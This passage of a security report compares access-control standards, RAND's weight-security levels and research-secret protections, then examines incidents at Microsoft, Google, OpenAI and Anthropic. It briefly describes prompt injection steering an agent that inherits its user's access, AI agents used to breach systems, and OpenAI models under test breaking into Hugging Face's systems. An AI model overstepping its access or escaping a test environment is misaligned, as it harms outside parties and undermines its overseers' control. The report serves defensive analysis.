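The last one is harder to apply, because an analyst who wants to know why the churn model fails for a certain group of customers needs both the model and its training records. A company whose weights are worth far more than its data may accept that difficulty, but at the telephone company, separating access to the two would mainly hinder the analyst's work.

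Under RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, only authorised users may start or change a training run, and staff get access to sensitive data only as they need it. The baseline also includes limits based on security clearance, which make more sense for a defence contractor than for a telephone company.

### Rules for AI systems and model files

The standards are more demanding for AI systems than for staff. Where an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, ETSI requires the organisation to limit the AI system's permissions there to what its function needs, and to assess the risk of those permissions (provision 5.1.2-6). No ETSI provision requires a risk assessment of each permission given to staff. ETSI also requires developers to manage the risk of functions that a system has but does not use, such as a model's ability to process images in a service that handles only text.

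ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after an organisation has applied controls, so it recommends continuous monitoring. This implies that an AI system would still be riskier than other software under the same controls.

NIST's least-privilege control (AC-6) applies the same rule to people and to non-human identities, including services and AI agents. NIST also expects that the access each one needs will change during a model's life. In the churn project, the data scientist needs to read widely at the start, the training pipeline needs its extract each time it retrains the model, and the live service needs only current records. If the rule is applied properly, each right ends with its stage. In practice, it will probably be applied much more strictly to the programs than to the data scientist, whose needs are harder to list in advance.

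The Cloud Security Alliance has a separate control for agents, IAM-18, which restricts them to the tools and plugins necessary "for the activity or use case at hand". This is stricter than the rule for employees, who get the access required by their job function rather than by a single task. The accompanying guidance tells organisations to give agents unique identities and to derive an agent's access to information from the credentials of the user it works for. Companies that deploy agents should also document the agents' privileged access much as they document that of users.

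If an agent's access is derived from its user's, the agent should never be able to reach more than the user can. But if the user's access is too broad, the agent's will be too. If the telephone company gives its analyst broad read access to the data warehouse, the analyst's agent can inherit that access, and an attacker might exploit it by hiding instructions in a document the agent reads. A company that wants strict limits on its agents therefore has to either tighten the analyst's access or give the agent narrower rights than the analyst has. The second option seems better for exploratory work.

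Even standards written for AI agents rely on general security standards for ordinary controls. Bregkou compares the Alliance's 247 controls with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, and finds that 104 have no counterpart in AIUC-1. AIUC-1 deliberately leaves 97 of those 104, such as controls for physical security and business continuity, to general standards like ISO/IEC 27001.

Where model weights or training data could be confidential, ETSI says developers must put "proportionate protections in place" (provision 5.2.1-4.2), but it does not define "proportionate". Ordinary access control would presumably be enough for the churn model, while a large language model might justify far more protection. RAND's security levels and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI cover the weights of such models.

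### Research, exceptions and cost

Some of the standards allow looser treatment. ETSI did not design its text for academics who create and test AI systems only for research and will not deploy them. This narrow form of the exemption for experimental work would not cover the telephone company, whose data scientists are not academics and intend to put the churn model into service.

The standard exempts systems that are never deployed, although data stolen from them can do just as much harm. A university team that trains a model on hospital records and never releases it falls outside the standard, though it would still have duties under data protection law and university policy. The exemption is easier to defend for provisions about running services, such as telling users about model updates, since an undeployed system has no users.

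Microsoft's suggested severity ratings have a similar problem because they depend partly on the data and partly on how the model is used. A model trained on sensitive personal data is listed under both "critical" and "high", while a model that is not in production and holds no information about production models is listed under "low". An early churn prototype trained on real customer records fits all three ratings. Microsoft says elsewhere that data of critical concern before machine learning should remain so afterwards, which suggests that the highest applicable rating should apply. Stanford's rule of classifying a project by its riskiest data gives the same result.

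When an organisation can't follow a rule, Microsoft recommends a documented exception approved by management, or a compensating control. It acknowledges that data science may need resources outside a strict compliance boundary, but says the work should still meet the existing requirements, if necessary by moving the data scientists and their tools into a compliant environment.

ETSI requires organisations that run AI systems to apply controls to the risks they identify, but lets them weigh what a control costs and how much risk they tolerate (provision 5.1.3-1.3). This is close to the reasoning of the Gordon-Loeb model and has the same weakness, because the company decides how much risk to tolerate and the customers who would suffer from a breach have no say. The clause presumably does not excuse a company from the specific requirements, such as the dedicated environments, so it mainly affects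 controls that go beyond them. In the invented example, the company could reject the remote desktop because of its cost, as long as it kept its data scientists in a separate environment with least privilege.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the main legal rule on the security of AI systems in Europe. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include tools for screening job applicants and, in most cases, for assessing people's creditworthiness, but normally not churn models. Providers must design these systems with an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The systems must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers also need measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality.

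The Article is therefore a stricter rule for certain systems, and it does not mention the access rights of the people who build them. OWASP classes the Act as outcome-based, unlike the control-focused ISO/IEC 27001. A provider has to show that it has reduced the risks sufficiently, but it can largely decide how to manage its data scientists. By Bregkou's count, the Act fully covers 50 of the Alliance's 247 controls, partly covers 112 and has no counterpart to 85, mainly because it does not prescribe infrastructure security. OWASP also warns that the Act leaves out the risk to a company's own secrets. A company guided only by the Act would have little reason to protect its researchers' unpublished methods.

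As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Providers need to check which timetable now applies to their system.

American guidance can gain legal weight indirectly. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, adds priorities for AI to NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. According to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the profile is not binding and does not replace existing frameworks, but regulators and plaintiffs suing after a breach could still use it as a benchmark for reasonable care.

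### How far the documents agree

| Document | Force | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI, EN 304 223 | Voluntary European standard | Training by role; dedicated development environments | Permissions only as function requires, with a risk assessment |
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | The organisation's own risk assessment decides | The organisation's own risk assessment decides |
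| NIST, overlay outline | Voluntary; no draft overlay yet | Moderate baseline | Moderate baseline, plus six of the 11 example controls |
| Cloud Security Alliance, AI Controls Matrix | Voluntary, with certification | Same controls for all; guidance adds closer review of data scientists | Agents limited to the tools a task needs |
| Microsoft, risk assessment | Advice | No production databases for research accounts; management approval for data | Severity rated by data and use |
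| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, for high-risk systems | No specific rule | Resilience appropriate to the risk |

None of these documents exempts data scientists in companies from the general baseline, and none imposes a complete second set of controls on them. Most require more of AI systems than of people. Their agreement is good evidence of what security professionals consider careful practice, and an auditor or judge could reasonably hold a company to that standard.

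The agreement across the six rows is weaker evidence than it appears, because the documents borrow from one another. ETSI lists OWASP's AI guide as a reference under ten of its 13 principles and the NCSC's 2023 guidelines under seven. Microsoft adapted ISO/IEC 27001, the Cloud Security Alliance extended its own cloud catalogue, and NIST is extending SP 800-53. An error in an older text could easily have passed into several newer ones.

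The documents also offer no measurements of whether their controls work. ETSI has a companion specification for checking that an AI system conforms to the standard, and the Alliance has a 320-item questionnaire. These can establish that a company has a separate development environment, for example, but not that companies with one lose less data than companies without. Establishing that would require comparing breaches in the two groups, or in the same companies before and after they adopted one. The Alliance, which also sells training and certificate exams, awards the first level of its AI certification based on a company's own answers.

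## Threat analyses for model weights and research secrets

ETSI calls for "proportionate" protection of model weights but does not define the term. Threat analyses help organizations decide what it should mean. Experts list the ways someone could steal an asset, judge which kinds of attacker could manage each one, and choose controls that block the routes open to the attackers they worry about. A company worried about amateur hackers can therefore choose different protection for the same file than one worried about a foreign intelligence service.

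### How RAND built its five levels

Most of this work on AI goes back to RAND (2024), a report on protecting the weights of frontier models (the most capable models of their time). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six government security specialists and two experts on insider threats.

The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by people, time and money. They collected 38 attack routes (attack vectors), ranging from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. They included a route if they found a real attack that had used it on some digital system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route against an average technology company with only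 basic protection. In an example from RAND (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 per cent chance.

The researchers generally put each control in the lowest security level whose attacker could plausibly use the attack route that the control blocks. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. Probably only states can use eight of the 38 routes, so a company concerned only about criminals can ignore them.

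| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough resources | One of the added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | No direct reading of weights, even by authorised staff |
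| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3, controls start to interfere with research because a company has to assume that a researcher may be the thief, or that a thief has taken over a researcher's computer.

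### What SL3 asks of researchers

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, develops the third level into a detailed framework of 262 controls adapted from NIST's catalogue SP 800-53. The controls address 31 attack routes that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND designed them so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months, and a company that already follows SP 800-53 should have many of them in place. The 2024 report only described its measures and was explicitly not intended as a standard. The new list is easier to audit or write into a contract because it is based on SP 800-53.

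At many companies, a researcher who studies how a large language model works internally would copy the weights to a convenient machine and open them in a notebook. Under the 2024 benchmark for SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few central places on dedicated machines, and researchers cannot make more copies. If the company needs another, for example to set up a new data centre, several people have to approve each new copy, including a senior executive such as the head of security.

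Nor can the researcher read the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can copy them. RAND offers three ways to work with them instead:

- The researcher calls functions that the security team has checked. Even an innocent-looking function can be dangerous, since one that returns a single weight can be run again and again until it has returned them all.
- The researcher runs any code at all, but on a server that limits how much output can leave.
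- The researcher works freely in a closed room, on computers with no outside connection, and nobody may carry storage devices in or out.

RAND limits the second option to 100 people, the third to 50, and the power to copy weights to 20. Nobody has permanent access. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and sensitive actions require a security review first, which RAND acknowledges may cause significant delay. Employees with access to the weights undergo extensive screening every six months.

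The output limit, a form of egress control, works only because frontier models are so large. RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need about 83 years to remove a 1-terabyte model. Someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or five months for a copy compressed to a quarter of the size, which could still work well. RAND therefore advises companies to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. It also mentions a much stricter limit, which keeps total output per year below 1 per cent of the weights' size. For a 1-terabyte model, that would leave each of the 50 researchers about 17 megabytes a month, which one set of charts could use up.

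The experts disagreed sharply about these limits. Some thought them very useful and almost painless, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Some also held that weights cannot be secure unless the company cuts access to a few dozen people at most, which others found unnecessary or impractical. RAND concedes that much existing work, including popular software for debugging and for studying models' internals, does not fit any of its three options. The people most affected would include researchers who study models' internals to check whether the models are safe.

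SL3 sets controls according to the asset being protected. A researcher who trains small models from scratch would notice little beyond the company-wide rules, while an engineer who repairs the servers that hold the weights would face the full set of controls.

### Why know-how is harder to lock up than a file

RAND left research methods out of its 2024 report because more people need to know them and a person can carry them in their head. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues analyzed the threats to these methods, which they call algorithmic insights. They define them as the techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems, such as a better way to clean training data or to run a finished model cheaply. They list 44 attack routes, 38 from RAND's work on weights and six new ones, which include looking over someone's shoulder, getting a researcher to reveal information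 in conversation, and learning from former employees.

An output limit cannot protect research secrets, because even the most valuable ideas can be described briefly. A 2-kilobyte description of a new training trick would take 18 seconds to pass through a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, one of RAND's examples for protecting weights. Experts at the workshop behind the RAND study said that someone could have given away the attention mechanism behind modern language models in casual talk at a party. Even amateurs can use several routes to steal secrets, including stolen passwords, badly configured systems and former staff, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

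A thief can run stolen weights immediately, but a stolen method is worth little to someone without the computers, data and engineers to apply it. A well-equipped rival can use the method in every model it builds afterwards. A method keeps its value until a competitor discovers it independently, which can take weeks or years. A company would be foolish to spend years building secure facilities to protect a method that will lose its value in weeks.

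The main defence is compartmentalisation, which limits how many people know the whole. The study sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five attackers. At ISL2, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. At ISL3, the company makes this formal. It labels documents by sensitivity, lists the members of each compartment, bans personal devices and USB sticks, and controls clipboard copying and screenshots.

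At ISL4, staff may work remotely only from approved fixed locations, must report certain relationships and must follow strict rules on foreign travel. At ISL5, they may not work on the protected methods from home, and the measures include on-site living quarters. Nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments, which is a serious drawback in AI research, where progress often comes from combining ideas from different areas. The controls for know-how are likely to hamper research more than the controls for weights, because most people can use weights without seeing them.

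The study also covers leaks through AI systems. A coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase could show a researcher a technique from a compartment the researcher isn't allowed to access. ISL4 bans AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own machines, which would remove one route for leaks. But an internal assistant with too much access could still reveal one team's secrets to another, so the assistant needs its own access limits at any security level.

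A company does not need to protect its model weights and research secrets at the same security level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at the fourth level and its methods at the second, because it thinks the weights are more likely to be targeted.

### The SL5 standard and the attempt to keep research fast

In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company could prepare for it. The paper comes from a non-profit task force that wants AI laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first draft, from March 2026, is a partial overlay on SP 800-53. It concentrates on measures that take years, such as building shielded facilities and persuading chip makers to add security features.

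The design has an outer network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models and run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Physical limits on bandwidth would make it hard to get the weights out of an enclave, even for a thief who had defeated every other defence. At least two authorised people must approve operations on the weights, and one of them must hold the highest of five staff clearance levels.

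The draft is designed to preserve speed mainly in the outer zone. Researchers there can try out code that has not passed full human review, and they can work from remote offices that meet the same physical standards. The draft also includes rules for a future in which AI models do much of the research. Models may write and run their own experiments, but only in confined environments with few privileges, outside the enclaves. Because the model's code is confined, nobody has to approve each experiment in advance, which is a sensible way to reconcile exploratory work with least privilege.

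The standard makes work harder for anyone who needs direct access to the weights. It places research on models' internals inside the enclaves, where it bans interactive coding, including notebooks. A researcher who now tries twenty small ideas in an afternoon would have to submit each one for testing and signing. Training a model across several sites may also become impractical, because large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media.

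Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or hijacked model as a kind of insider threat, but this version has no measures aimed specifically at it and relies on the overlap with defences against spies. They are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and they say no existing method reliably detects malicious content hidden in outside data.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a narrower SL5 facility that runs finished models and that organisations could build now with proven technology. The facility depends on fixed software and limited connectivity, so it would suit a national security agency far better than a research team.

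### What the leading developers have committed to

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that ties stronger security to more dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale most directly. The 2025 editions of its Frontier Safety Framework recommend security at about SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 uses its own scale and requires a "High" standard of security controls for models that reach "High" capability.

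Anthropic used a method similar to RAND's in its report on the ASL-3 Security Standard, which it first applied in May 2025. The report identifies attackers, assets and attack routes, then sets out access controls, monitoring and audits. The standard is meant to defend against roughly the same attackers as RAND's SL3, but it does not guarantee protection against the most sophisticated insiders. All three frameworks are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them.

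The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is harder for companies to abandon. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models, and all three companies signed. Its safety and security chapter requires them to name the attackers their defences should stop, including at least insiders and outsiders without state backing, which is close to SL3. Signatories must also keep a register of where they store unreleased weights, encrypt them, restrict and monitor access, check the backgrounds of staff who could reach them, and have outsiders test the defences. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already free to download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

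The companies probably fall short of the level that these documents imply. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying that neither is fully at SL3 and that the necessary fixes could slow model development. Anthropic acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its measures would not stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the required level.

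In 2024 RAND listed several priorities, among them fewer people with access and central storage of weights, and judged all of them feasible within six to 12 months. Two and a half years later, two of the richest companies in the field apparently still have gaps at SL3. The most likely explanation is that the controls took more research time than the companies were willing to give up, which should make other organisations wary of RAND's estimate.

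### How far to trust expert judgement

These analyses rely on very little data about attacks on AI developers. RAND's real-world cases show that each attack route has worked somewhere, but not how often it works or what it would achieve against a company that trains models. Nobody has compared thefts from companies at SL2 and SL3. The feasibility scores are rounded summaries of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the routes.

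RAND thinks the scores may understate the danger, because states hide their best methods and victims often notice an intrusion only years later. The scores could also overstate it, because security specialists are not the ones who lose a month of research. In the study of algorithmic insights, only one of the 20 participants had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. Answers also depended on participants' backgrounds. Those from the intelligence world mostly considered shielded rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were worth the money.

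The experts largely agreed on the cheaper levels, SL1 and SL2, but disagreed about the two most expensive. Some thought SL3 would already stop everyone, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder the strongest states. The case for basic controls is therefore good, even though nobody has measured their effect. A company that adopts SL4 is mostly relying on one school of thought.

The experts also disagreed about which measures in a level reduce risk the most. This matters for applying the Gordon-Loeb model, which requires an estimate of how much risk each extra dollar removes. RAND gives only a rough estimate of the combined effect of all the measures in a level, so a company that can afford half of the SL3 measures gets little guidance on which ones to choose.

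Like the standards, these documents borrow from one another. The SL3 framework, the insight levels, the SL5 standard and Google DeepMind's recommendations all use RAND's 2024 classes of attacker, so a mistake in those classes would affect all four.

### What an ordinary company can use

RAND wrote its security levels for a handful of frontier developers and left out models whose weights don't need to be kept secret. Many ordinary companies now build on models that are free to download, so they need to protect only their own changes to the weights and the data they used. For companies in general, RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) recommends safeguards in proportion to the risk at each stage of a project. For weights, it recommends encryption and role-based access.

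Most of the first two levels carry over well. The telephone company could keep its churn model in one central store, on servers, not laptops, and log who opens it. It could remove access on the day someone leaves and share its methods only with the teams that use them. These measures are cheap, and the experts hardly disputed them.

One measure from SL3 is also easy to adopt. The retention team needs the churn model's scores but not the model file, so the company can offer the scores as a service and let almost nobody download the file. A bank has a stronger reason to do this with its fraud model, because a criminal with a copy could take their time testing transactions against it.

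Output limits protect small models poorly. A churn model might be only 5 megabytes, which would take about half a day to copy out at 400 kilobytes an hour. The same limit would protect the company's customer records much better, because a million records of 1 kilobyte each would take more than three months to copy out, giving someone a fair chance to notice. At an ordinary company, egress control is therefore more urgent for the notebooks and the customer extract than for the model. It still would not stop a thief who wanted only a few thousand chosen customers' records.

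RAND's levels also measure only protection against theft. For the telephone company, a rival with a copy of the churn model is a smaller worry than an employee who changes the model to ignore certain customers. Requiring a second person to approve any change to the live model addresses that danger and takes a few minutes per release.

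## Incidents involving research staff and research systems

RAND's experts had very little data on attacks against AI developers when they scored attack routes. Six incidents at Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now public in enough detail to compare with the experts' reasoning. One was an accident, two involved employees whom US prosecutors charged, and three were intrusions from outside. Only one of the six has gone through a trial. The accounts of the other five come from companies protecting their reputations, prosecutors making a case and security firms advertising their skills.

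### Microsoft's storage link

Researchers in Microsoft's AI division published image-recognition models on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with a link to download them from Microsoft's cloud storage. The link contained a shared access signature, a code that grants access to anyone who has the link. According to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, a report by Wiz, the security company that found the problem, the link gave access to the whole storage account. Besides the models, the account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages.

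Whoever creates such a link chooses which files it covers, what its holder can do with them and when it expires. All three settings were too permissive in this case. The link covered everything in the account and let strangers change and delete files as well as read them. The researchers first published it in July 2020 with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021 somebody extended it by thirty years.

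Granting permission to change files was arguably the worst of these mistakes. The models were in a format based on Python's pickle, so an intruder could have planted malicious code in files that people downloaded because they trusted Microsoft. Neither company reported anyone doing so.

Microsoft (2023) described the damage more mildly, saying that the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk, and that the backups belonged to two former employees. Wiz had found passwords to Microsoft services in the backups, though some may have stopped working when those employees left. Microsoft also disclosed that its scanner, which searches the company's public code for exposed credentials, had found the link, but the system or its operators had wrongly marked the alert as a false positive. Microsoft cancelled the link in June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it, and widened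 the scanner's rules to catch any link that grants excessive permissions or lasts too long.

Administrators had little other chance of noticing the mistake, because a researcher could create such a link on their own computer without leaving any record in the storage system. Microsoft advises an expiry of one hour or less, which suits a transfer between two programs but not a public download page that has to work for years. Wiz's proposal to keep public files in a separate storage account fits research better, because even a badly made link would then expose only files that researchers meant to publish.

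### The Google engineer

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. The job gave Ding access to confidential information about the data centres' hardware and software and the AI models that ran on them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence showed that Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then began setting up another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer.

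In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, but the trade-secret convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). He called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*).

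How the files got past Google's defences is less certain. The 2024 indictment, summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, alleges that Ding copied text from Google's files into a note-taking program on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs. This allegedly evaded Google's data loss prevention system, which is meant to stop confidential material from leaving the network. Prosecutors also allege that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. The jury did not need to accept either claim to convict.

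If the allegations are right, the badge system recorded where a badge was but not who carried it, and the software missed confidential text once it was in a new file. A limit on the volume of outgoing data would hardly have helped. Two thousand pages of plain text come to perhaps 6 megabytes, which could be sent in 15 hours under RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, and Ding took about a year. Blocking uploads to personal accounts, as many companies do, would have been more useful, though Google would have had to distinguish an employee's personal account on its own cloud service from the company's accounts.

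### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The US Department of Justice announced the arrest of an engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025 in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The engineer is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, and has pleaded not guilty. The allegations about who planted the recorder remain unproven.

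Prosecutors say the engineer had no authority to enter the room, which only executives and their assistants could book. The room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere in the office recorded the engineer near it on several dates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). After the device was found, OpenAI installed a camera there, which allegedly filmed the engineer checking behind the television. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the complaint also describes an unattended bag in another room that held the engineer's wallet and a second recorder. OpenAI called the device "sophisticated", although the hardware was a microcontroller that sells for $24.

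Officials first presented the case as a matter of national security, but in November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that the engineer had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A judge then granted bail, remarking that there was "no spy story" at present, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of the engineer's devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that they also found trade-secret material on the engineer's computer. An engineer could have such material through ordinary work, so the trial, set for 20 January, will have to establish its significance. OpenAI had said in October that it saw no sign of improper access to model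 weights, source code or customer data.

According to prosecutors, OpenAI controlled who could book the room but did not adequately control who could enter it. An inexpensive lock that opened only for people on the booking list would have been a better control.

The engineer also allegedly had help from an AI system. According to the complaint, the engineer asked a productivity tool where company leaders and outside partners met. A court filing described in a Reuters investigation of November 2026, carried by NDTV, says an AI tool for OpenAI's employees also found internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warned that an internal assistant could carry research secrets from one team to another. The alleged leak here concerned travel and meetings, which suggests that an assistant's access needs limits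 even when no research secrets are at stake.

### Three intrusions from outside

In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model, according to the Reuters investigation. OpenAI says the hacker reached only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace chat service. Staff were discussing the technology of a leading model in those channels, so almost any employee's login would have been enough to read about it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, had written an internal memo on the danger of Chinese infiltration and shared it with some board members after the breach.

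In July 2026, the security start-up Hacktron gained access to OpenAI's code while taking part in the company's programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. According to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, the researchers got into the server of OpenAI's public discussion forum, which runs on outside software called Discourse. There they found tokens that keep users logged in, including some belonging to OpenAI employees. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT, where the researchers could use them to read files in OpenAI's private code store and propose a change to a document there.

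OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of the report and paid $6,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. The company blamed one flaw in Discourse and one of its own. It restricted what the forum's tokens could do, cancelled the affected ones, and said it found only "limited reads" of information about private code and changes to it in its records. The researchers say they stopped when they realised how sensitive the material was, and that nobody accepted their proposed change.

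The forum held no research, and its server was probably not a high priority for protection. It mattered because its passes also worked on other systems and because ChatGPT could reach the code on an employee's behalf. Letting an AI assistant inherit its user's rights is dangerous because whoever controls the user's account can also use the assistant. The intrusion was also fast. An earlier Claude model had failed to turn the flaw into a working attack, but Anthropic released a stronger model that evening, and it succeeded by the next day. The forum was running an outdated component, and delays in replacing such components become more dangerous as attackers' tools improve.

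The security start-up Cathedral Systems used AI agents to get into Anthropic's systems and reported it in early October 2026. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's human researchers had tried for a few days without success, and the agents then succeeded in less than 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in third-party business software and reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages. Inc. Russia, citing the Washington Post, reports that the messages included discussions of Anthropic's most advanced models.

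Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said that Cathedral did not reach source code or model weights, that its own monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral's report, and that it cut off access the same day. It kept the affected services offline until the suppliers confirmed their fixes. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the findings, called them serious and thought Anthropic could have handled its suppliers better.

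Cathedral sells security services, so it benefits from a dramatic story. But OpenAI took the firm seriously enough to announce on 2 November that Cathedral's researchers would help test its own defences.

### OpenAI's shared code and research sandboxes

OpenAI made that announcement after Reuters asked it for comment on its security practices. Five people familiar with those practices told Reuters that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, a "monorepo", and that anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Until recently, the repository's size and complexity gave it some protection because a thief would have struggled to find anything, but AI agents can now search that much material.

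OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the shared store contains neither all of its code nor critical details of its models, such as the weights. However, people who know OpenAI's systems told Mint that the shared store holds a large body of the company's algorithmic secrets. Both descriptions could be accurate if the separate stores hold the most valuable methods and the shared store holds many lesser ones. Research documentation was also a concern because OpenAI used to keep much of it on GitHub and Slack, but the company and one of Reuters' sources say it has since restricted access to sensitive work.

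Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including sandboxes, the closed environments where researchers run difficult tests on new models. Employees often modified the tools for their own work, and nobody consistently checked the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly, and it has moved engineers to security work. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, so research test systems need security review as much as live services do.

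The sandboxes illustrate the problem with exempting experimental work from security controls. Colleagues reuse a tool that someone changed for one experiment, and an exemption that was reasonable for a weak model stays in place as more capable models run inside the tool.

### Equal or stricter controls

Ordinary controls, applied properly, would probably have prevented three of the six incidents.

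| Incident | Control that was missing or failed | Would equal controls have sufficed? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's storage link | Narrow rights and a short life for the link; follow-up of the scanner's alert | Yes |
| Recorder at OpenAI (alleged) | A lock and a camera for a sensitive room | Yes |
| Hacktron at OpenAI | Up-to-date forum software; separate logins for the forum and staff tools | Yes |
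| Cathedral at Anthropic | Limits on outside business software; limits on who can read research discussions | Partly |
| OpenAI breach of 2023 | Limits on who can read research discussions | Probably not |
| Google trade secrets | Control over copying text out of confidential files; fewer people with access to them | Probably not |

Wiz argues that data scientists and engineers need additional checks and safeguards because they handle so much data. The argument has some merit, since researchers publish large files for strangers to download and accountants rarely do. But a marketing team sharing a folder of videos can make the same mistake. Microsoft already had a scanner to catch the problem, but nobody acted on its alert. Separate rules for researchers would have depended on the same follow-up.

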